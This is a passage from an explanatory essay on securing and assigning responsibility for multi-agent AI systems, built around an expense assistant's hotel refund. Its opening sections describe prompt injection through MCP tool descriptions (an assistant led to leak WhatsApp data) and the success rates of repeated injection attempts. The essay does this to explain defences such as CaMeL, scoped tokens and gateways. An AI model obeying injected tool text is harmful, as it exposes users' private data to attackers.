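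Malicious instructions can also spread through tool descriptions. The NSA reports a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an assistant that also had access to WhatsApp. The server had no access to messages, but the assistant's model read its tool description along with all the others, and the description led the assistant to hand over the user's WhatsApp data. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one later. A company can guard against this by recording each approved description and requiring new approval whenever it changes, though it then has to review harmless updates too.

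Models have become better at resisting such text, but attackers can keep trying. In tests Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a single attempt succeeded about one time in twenty, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. Newer models will have different rates, but repeated attempts still matter for the expense assistant because anyone who knows an employee's address can send ten emails.

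A second model that looks for injected instructions can reduce the rate further. But it has to read the suspicious text, so the text can influence it too, and it may miss the same attacks as the first model.

### Separating the plan from the data

A stronger defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL that works roughly as follows for the refund:

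1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: find the cancellation email, extract the cancellation number, send the number to the hotel.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

A sentence in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The policy can also limit where values go. For example, it could allow a number from the hotel's email to go back to the hotel but never allow a salary to leave the company. Such rules depend on correct data labels and a correctly written policy.

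The protection makes the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injected instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Other strict policies have reduced the number of completed tasks by up to 30%. Some requests do not fit the method. If an employee writes "do whatever the hotel's email asks", the plan depends on the email, so the assistant must refuse, ask a person or give up the separation.

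*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, proposes deliberately restricting agents so that they can no longer solve arbitrary tasks. This suits an expense assistant, which has a short list of jobs, much better than a general assistant.

Separation also does not stop the email from giving a false amount, or the model that reads it from returning the wrong number. The company can apply the method only to its own models. When it sends a message to the hotel's agent, it can label text as untrusted, but it cannot see whether the hotel's software enforces the label.

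### Permission after two handovers

The danger comes from agents that are permitted to do more than the people whose text they read, because an attacker who controls such an agent can use its permissions. An attacker gains little from controlling an agent that has no permissions.

Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with an example from a shared computer. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data. The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

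An assistant with access to every expense claim is a deputy of the same kind. If an employee asks it about a colleague's hotel bill, the assistant's request to the ledger server must identify the employee. Otherwise the server will check only whether the assistant may read the claim, and will allow the request even if the employee may not.

Each handover makes this harder. Suppose that the employee may request refunds for her own bookings, the assistant may request refunds of up to €500, and the hotel's agent may refund any booking in the chain. The request should carry only what all three permissions have in common,

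*P*(employee) ∩ *P*(assistant) ∩ *P*(hotel's agent),

which is a refund of up to €500 on one of her bookings. When the request reaches the chain's payment service, it has passed from the employee to the assistant and from the assistant to the hotel's agent. What is left of her permission depends on how the agents passed it on.

| How permission travels | What the payment service can check | Main weakness |
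|---|---|---|
| The agents pass along the employee's own token | That somebody holds the employee's token | Anyone who holds the token can act as the employee wherever it is valid |
| Each agent uses its own permission | That the hotel's agent made the request | The limits on the employee and the assistant have disappeared |
| Each agent exchanges its token for a narrower one | Who made the request, through which agents and within what limits | Both companies must trust the services that issue the tokens |

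A *token* here is a piece of data that proves permission, much like a key card. The last method gives the right result, and OAuth, the standard that MCP's authorisation is based on, has an extension for exchanging tokens. Exchanging tokens works well inside one company, where a single service can issue all of them. The hotel chain and the company share no such service, so they would have to set one up or agree to recognise each other's.

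Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules out the first method. It requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, and the server to reject tokens issued for anyone else. It also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. WorkOS's *Resource Indicators in OAuth 2.0* (2026) explains that without a named recipient, a token for one application may also work at another, which creates a confused deputy problem. When each token is tied to one recipient, an attacker who breaks into the email server cannot use the tokens stolen there to access the ledger.

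Limiting each token to a named recipient requires more tokens and creates more ways for a task to stop halfway. The service that issues tokens must also support named recipients, and not every service does. Secure tokens are short-lived, but the hotel takes five working days to pay. The Agentic AI Foundation points to refresh tokens, which let software renew its access, and to requesting extra permissions only when a task needs them. Renewal keeps the task going but gives a thief longer to use a stolen credential. Extra requests interrupt the employee, who may start approving them without reading them.

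Restricting an access token to one service does not limit what its holder may do there. The NSA describes an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that received blanket access to a user's account. Malicious tools could use that access to read private projects and publish their contents in public ones. A token valid only at GitHub would still have allowed both steps. Preventing them would have required separate permissions for each project, and for reading and writing.

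### What MCP leaves to developers

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA considered MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI services but argued that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and many servers require no proof of identity. Others check the caller's identity but do not distinguish between permission to read a record and permission to delete it. Once a user has approved a server, it can often gain new abilities without further approval.

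The guidance quotes the 2025 text of the specification: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The principles include getting the user's consent before sharing data or running a tool. This limitation is real, and most protocols share it. MCP can define a message that asks for the employee's consent, but it cannot make a client show her that message.

Some of the criticism is already out of date. The July 2026 version removed sessions, and the security company Akamai found that this ended session hijacking at the protocol level, one of the NSA's concerns. Akamai adds that the new version leaves developers to build the important security boundaries themselves. SecurityWeek reports a new risk from long-running tasks, which a client can start with almost no effort and which can tie up a server for a long time. It stresses that the danger lies in the servers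 people build on the new version, not in the protocol itself.

The requirement to name a token's recipient has been in the specification since June 2025, but WorkOS (2026) describes it and the matching check by servers as "still widely omitted". A server that skips the check still passes ordinary tests, because legitimate clients send it the right tokens. The company can find the fault by sending the server a token issued for a different recipient and checking whether the server accepts it.

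### Gateways and concentrated trust

Companies cannot rely on every team to get this right, so many put a gateway between their agents and all outside servers. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a common pattern in which developers connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for the company's infrastructure could question it. A gateway lets the company keep one list of permitted servers, apply one set of rules and cut off a compromised tool for everyone at once.

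A gateway, like other software checks, enforces a €500 limit far more reliably than it detects an injected instruction. The NSA calls security proxies designed for MCP "limited and still maturing" and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

That caution is partly about the risks the gateway itself creates. It has to read the messages it inspects, including medical receipts and salaries. If it also holds the credentials for 40 servers, anyone who takes it over can use all 40. In joint guidance issued in April 2026, the NSA and Australian and other agencies warn that agents with too many privileges make a single compromise more damaging, and the same reasoning applies to a gateway. An outage would also stop every agent in the company, unless the gateway lets traffic through unchecked when it fails.

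A gateway can become a confused deputy. Some designs replace each agent's token with the gateway's own master credential, because a single credential is easier to manage. Every request to the ledger server then appears to come from the gateway, so the server can no longer check whether an employee is asking about her own claim or a colleague's.

The company can avoid this by letting the gateway refuse calls but not make them on its own authority. The ledger server would still require a token issued for the ledger, on behalf of a particular employee, and check it against its own rules. The company would then have to maintain rules in two places, and conflicts between them will sometimes block legitimate work. But an attacker who took over the gateway would get only the tokens that passed through it, each valid at one server and for a short time.

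## Responsibility: who answers for a system nobody fully controls

Suppose the hotel's refund goes to the wrong person. The employee photographed a creased card slip, and the document model read the last four digits as 4417 instead of 4471. The orchestrator copied those digits into its request to the hotel chain. The chain's agent found another guest whose card ended in 4417, paid that guest €180 and marked the task completed. The assistant recorded a credit, and no person looked at it because the amount was below €500.

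People who ask who is responsible for a loss may be asking about cause, prevention or liability. A part *caused* the loss if the loss would not have happened without its error. A company could have *prevented* the loss if it had the information and the means to stop it. A company is *liable* if the law or a contract makes it pay. The document model helped to cause this loss, but a program cannot be liable for the €180. An insurer may have to pay for a loss that it did not cause and could not have prevented.

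The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they were free to act differently. He rejected two common alternatives. Blaming whoever is at the top can mean blaming someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole group treats an official who objected like one who pushed the decision through.

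### One wrong refund, six organisations

We can ask the same questions about companies. Assume that the expense company bought its orchestration software from an outside firm.

| Organisation | What it contributed | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier B (document model) | Its model misread two digits | The photograph, but not the purpose of the digits | The model's training, so that it marks unclear digits |
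| Supplier C (large model) | Its model copied the digits into the request | The plan and the extracted text, but not the photograph | The model's training, so that it checks such details more often |
| Orchestrator's maker | Its software passes extracted text on unchecked | How the software treats such text, but not this customer's refunds | A standard check of card numbers, for all its customers at once |
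| Email provider | It delivered the cancellation confirmation | The emails it stores | Almost nothing |
| Hotel chain | Its agent paid a card that was not on the booking | The booking and the right card | A rule that refunds go only to the card that paid |
| Expense company | It chose the parts and set the €500 limit | The right card digits, which were in its ledger | A comparison with the ledger, or a lower limit |

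Several of these organisations could have saved the refund by acting differently. Even the email provider contributed in a weak sense, because the assistant would not have asked for the money without the confirmation. Causation alone is therefore too broad a test for blame. The column on knowledge narrows the list, since only the hotel chain and the expense company had the right digits. Each could have compared them with the wrong ones with almost no effort.

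### Finding the step that went wrong

The table is harder to fill in for a real case than for an invented one, because someone has to read the log to find the responsible agent and step. Researchers call this search *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for it called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

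They define the error to look for as follows. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did much worse, naming the right agent at most 53.5% of the time and the right step at most 14.2%. On Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built system and the more realistic part of the test, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time.

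Under this definition, the document model is to blame for the lost refund because its misreading came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later part has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, they blame that part. The hotel's agent would be at fault if checking cards was its job, and the document model would be at fault if nobody had that job. Two sensible rules can therefore assign blame differently for the same log. Choosing between them requires knowing who had which duty, and companies settle that in contracts before anything goes wrong.

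Error attribution has improved since 2025. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A method that only traces where information came from would link these steps without showing which one introduced the error. BLADE selects the handovers that probably matter and uses a model to judge whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. The final judgement then takes every step into account, including those without a finding.

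BLADE identified the right step in 31.0% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When and the right agent in 58.6%. For failures from automatically generated systems, the figures were 54.0% and 66.7%. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model together with its scaffold and reached 29.3% for the step and 68.4% for the agent on the Magentic-One failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that they prompted directly, scored 10.3% and 60.3%. It often identified the right agent but the wrong step, which would give an engineer little help with a repair.

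Scores on some newer benchmarks are much higher. BLADE reached 80.9% on runs in which researchers had deliberately inserted an error. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can leave traces that reveal them. In one set of runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step that included reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignored what the reasoning said. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that saw one turn at a time found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

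Xu and Gao also tested a predictor that labels every agent in the conversation as faulty. On a lenient score that gives partial credit, it got 49.2% and GPT-4.1 got 50.0%. When they counted only answers that named exactly the faulty agents, it got 1.5% and GPT-4.1 got 20.7%. Thompson's objection to blaming the whole group also applies to the lenient score.

A method that finds the right step 31% of the time is useful for debugging, because an engineer can check its suggestion and move on. BLADE's model calls cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 test runs, so a wrong suggestion wastes little money. But the method's suggestions are poor evidence in a dispute about who should pay, because it would name the wrong agent in about 41 out of 100 failures like those from Magentic-One.

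### What a shared log would have to record

These results also come from favourable conditions, since the researchers had one log covering every agent. Even so, Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because the logs record what the agents wrote but not what they had read.

TraceElephant adds the missing material by recording each step's agent, complete input, output, and any tool call with its arguments, result and status. It also includes the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's overall design. Given all this and the correct answer to the task, the main method identified the agent at fault in 66% of cases and the faulty step in 30%. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%, but the expense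 company cannot rerun the hotel chain's agent.

Across companies, a log needs a few more things:

- **A common request number.** Each company has to attach the same identifier to its part of the work, or nobody can match the entries. Trace Context, a web standard, already defines one that travels with a request.
- **An identity that leads to somebody who can answer.** The name "refund agent" is not enough. The record should tie the agent's cryptographic key to a legal entity and give the versions of the software and the model, as far as the supplier discloses the model honestly.
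- **The authority behind the request.** The log should name the person for whom the agent acted and the limits on its permission, which can get lost when agents hand work over.

The inputs are the most useful part of the log and also the most private. They include the employee's name, her card slip and perhaps a medical receipt. The hotel chain's log would contain the booking of the guest who got the money by mistake. EU data protection law lets companies keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A company that stores every input for years in case of a dispute may break that law, and it also holds more data that thieves would want to steal.

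Cryptography can ease the conflict. Each company keeps its full log to itself and gives the other only a *digest*, a short string that a hash function *H* computes from the entry. For message *m*ᵢ, the digest could be

*d*ᵢ = *H*(*d*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is a random string. The random string matters because short messages are easy to guess. If *m*ᵢ were only the end of a card number, anyone could otherwise try all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Including the previous digest means that nobody can later change or remove an entry without changing every digest after it. If the two companies disagree, they can open the relevant entries to an auditor, who recomputes the digests.

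The digests prove only that an entry has not changed since the company made it. If both companies log the messages between them, each can expose an omission by the other. But nobody outside the hotel chain can tell whether it recorded what its agent did between receiving the request and paying the money. A2A lets agents hide those steps, and Xiong and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to debug failures, verify behaviour and assign liability. They expect companies to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

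### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides some of the duties along the supply chain. Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses one. Most of the duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate employees. An assistant that only processes expense claims is probably not high-risk.

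Article 25 determines when a provider's duties pass to somebody else. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes them on if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. If the personnel department started using the assistant's records to score employees' honesty, the company would probably have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and would have to manage the risks, document the system and keep logs as a provider would. The original provider would still have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

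Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its parts, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its own duties. This requirement fits the three model suppliers well but the hotel chain poorly, because the chain is the other party to a transaction and does not supply a part of the assistant.

Whatever their customers do, makers of general-purpose models must document each model and tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The maker of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

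The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to Mills, the new regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but the EU's AI Office still received its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. The delay still matters for composed systems, because the maker of a model can already be fined for poor documentation, while a lender that combines several models has another year to prepare.

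None of this decides who repays the €180, since the Act sets duties and fines but no compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, does provide for compensation. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of several liable companies, which is a good answer to the problem of many hands. But it covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, not a payment to the wrong card, so this case depends on contracts and payment law.

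### Is an orchestrator a model or a system?

Under the Act, a model is one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. Sakana AI describes Fugu both as "itself a language model" and as "a multi-agent system that behaves like a single model". Both descriptions are accurate, because the trained part that chooses and instructs the workers is a model, while the service customers call also includes the workers and the software that connects them.

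The label affects who has to do what. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 use 10²³ training operations as a rough mark for a general-purpose model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Sakana AI's Conductor, would pass the mark if its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

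6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³.

But under the same guidelines, a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes the maker of a new one only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Training an existing model as an orchestrator on a set like the Conductor's 960 problems would take far less.

An orchestrator's maker could therefore have few duties under the Act while selling a service that rivals the strongest models. The makers of the worker models would each have to test their own model, but nobody would have to test the combination. The threshold for systemic risk has the same gap because it is based on the operations used to train the orchestrator, not those used to train its workers. The Commission can close the gap in individual cases by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. One criterion is which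 tools the model can use, and the Commission could argue that worker models are tools.

Fugu does not currently test this, because Sakana AI's *API Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 28 September, exclude the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, without giving a reason. An expense company in the euro area could not use Fugu for its disputed claims. The Act may still matter to some of Fugu's customers, because it also covers companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use inside it. One example could be a consultancy in Tokyo that used Fugu to rank job applicants for a client in Paris.

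### Auditing the whole chain

At a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Neumann and Singh proposed a different way to examine such services. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, they observe that most audits test either a model by itself or a finished application from outside. Neither kind of audit traces a bad result through the parts that produced it.

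They call the missing object the *cascade*, meaning the accumulated effect of the parts on one another. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's support chatbot. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a therapeutic reply. A passing complaint has become a formal report about her mental health, although each part may have done roughly what its maker intended.

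Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace data through the cascade, recording what each part adds, removes or rewrites, and to follow the organisations involved, checking what each can see and control. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between a salad and a blended soup, whose ingredients can no longer be separated. Many AI supply chains are closer to the soup because their parts affect one another through loops and repeated calls.

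Their proposal is a research programme, and they do not test an audit of this kind on a real chain. Agents that assemble a new chain for each request make such an audit harder. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing the instructions that keep a model safe could help attackers get round them, and they suggest disclosing such details selectively.

The auditor also needs permission from every company involved, and a company with nothing to gain can refuse. The outside audits promised under the White House accord of September 2026 would help only if they cover more than each company's own models. An auditor who may examine only what Supplier C builds could report on the large model, but not on the orchestration software that feeds it or the hotel's agent that acts on its requests.

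### One company or all of them

A simpler approach is to make one company responsible for everything, which can also give it a stronger financial reason to prevent losses. Suppose that checking the card number costs 4 cents per refund and prevents one wrong payment of €180 in every 1,000 refunds, an average saving of 18 cents per refund. If the law split each loss equally among six companies, the one that paid for the check would save only 3 cents per refund, so it would have no financial reason to pay for it. A company that bore the whole loss would save all 18 cents, more than the check costs.

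The deployer is the obvious party to hold responsible. It chose the parts, decided what the assistant may do, and is the company the employee knows. She should not have to find out which of six organisations misread her card slip. But the deployer may be able to do little about a fault in another organisation's model, and suppliers' contracts can leave it to cover the costs.

Sakana AI's terms, for example, disclaim responsibility for output that results from other companies' services and require the customer to check all output before using it. If Sakana AI owes damages for ordinary negligence, they are capped at what the customer paid in the previous six months. A customer that spends $200 a month could recover at most $1,200, while 50 wrong refunds of €180 come to €9,000. The terms also forbid customers to enter personal information, so a customer that sent in an employee's card slip would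 have broken them. Sakana AI also does not have to keep the inputs and outputs, which a customer would need to prove its case.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that software companies claimed the rights of ownership while refusing the liability that usually comes with them.

Making the orchestrator's maker responsible for everything would correct that imbalance. The maker can repair a fault for all its customers at once, and it sees patterns that no single customer could. But it doesn't know that this customer lets the assistant move money without a person's approval, or how the hotel chain pays refunds. If it had to answer for every supplier's mistakes, it would probably offer fewer models and refuse risky customers. Some of that caution would be welcome, but the arrangement would also favour large companies that can afford the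 losses.

In the refund case, the hotel chain is the best party to bear the loss, because it held the booking and could have refused to pay a card that did not match it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called such a party the "cheapest cost avoider". No general rule can identify that party in advance, because in the next case it may be the document model's supplier. A workable compromise is for the deployer to compensate the employee at once and then recover the money from whichever company failed to do a job it had accepted. The orchestrator's maker would be responsible for what it controls, including its choice of models, the text it passes between them and the records it keeps.

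This compromise depends on contracts that assign the jobs and on logs that both sides can check. It also works better if somebody examines the linked systems before money goes missing. A full audit would cost far more than an expense assistant is likely to lose, though it could be worthwhile for a lender that decides thousands of loans. With the hotel chain's agreement, the expense company could instead send a test refund with two digits of the card number swapped and see whether anyone stopped it. This test would have shown that neither company compared the card with its own records.
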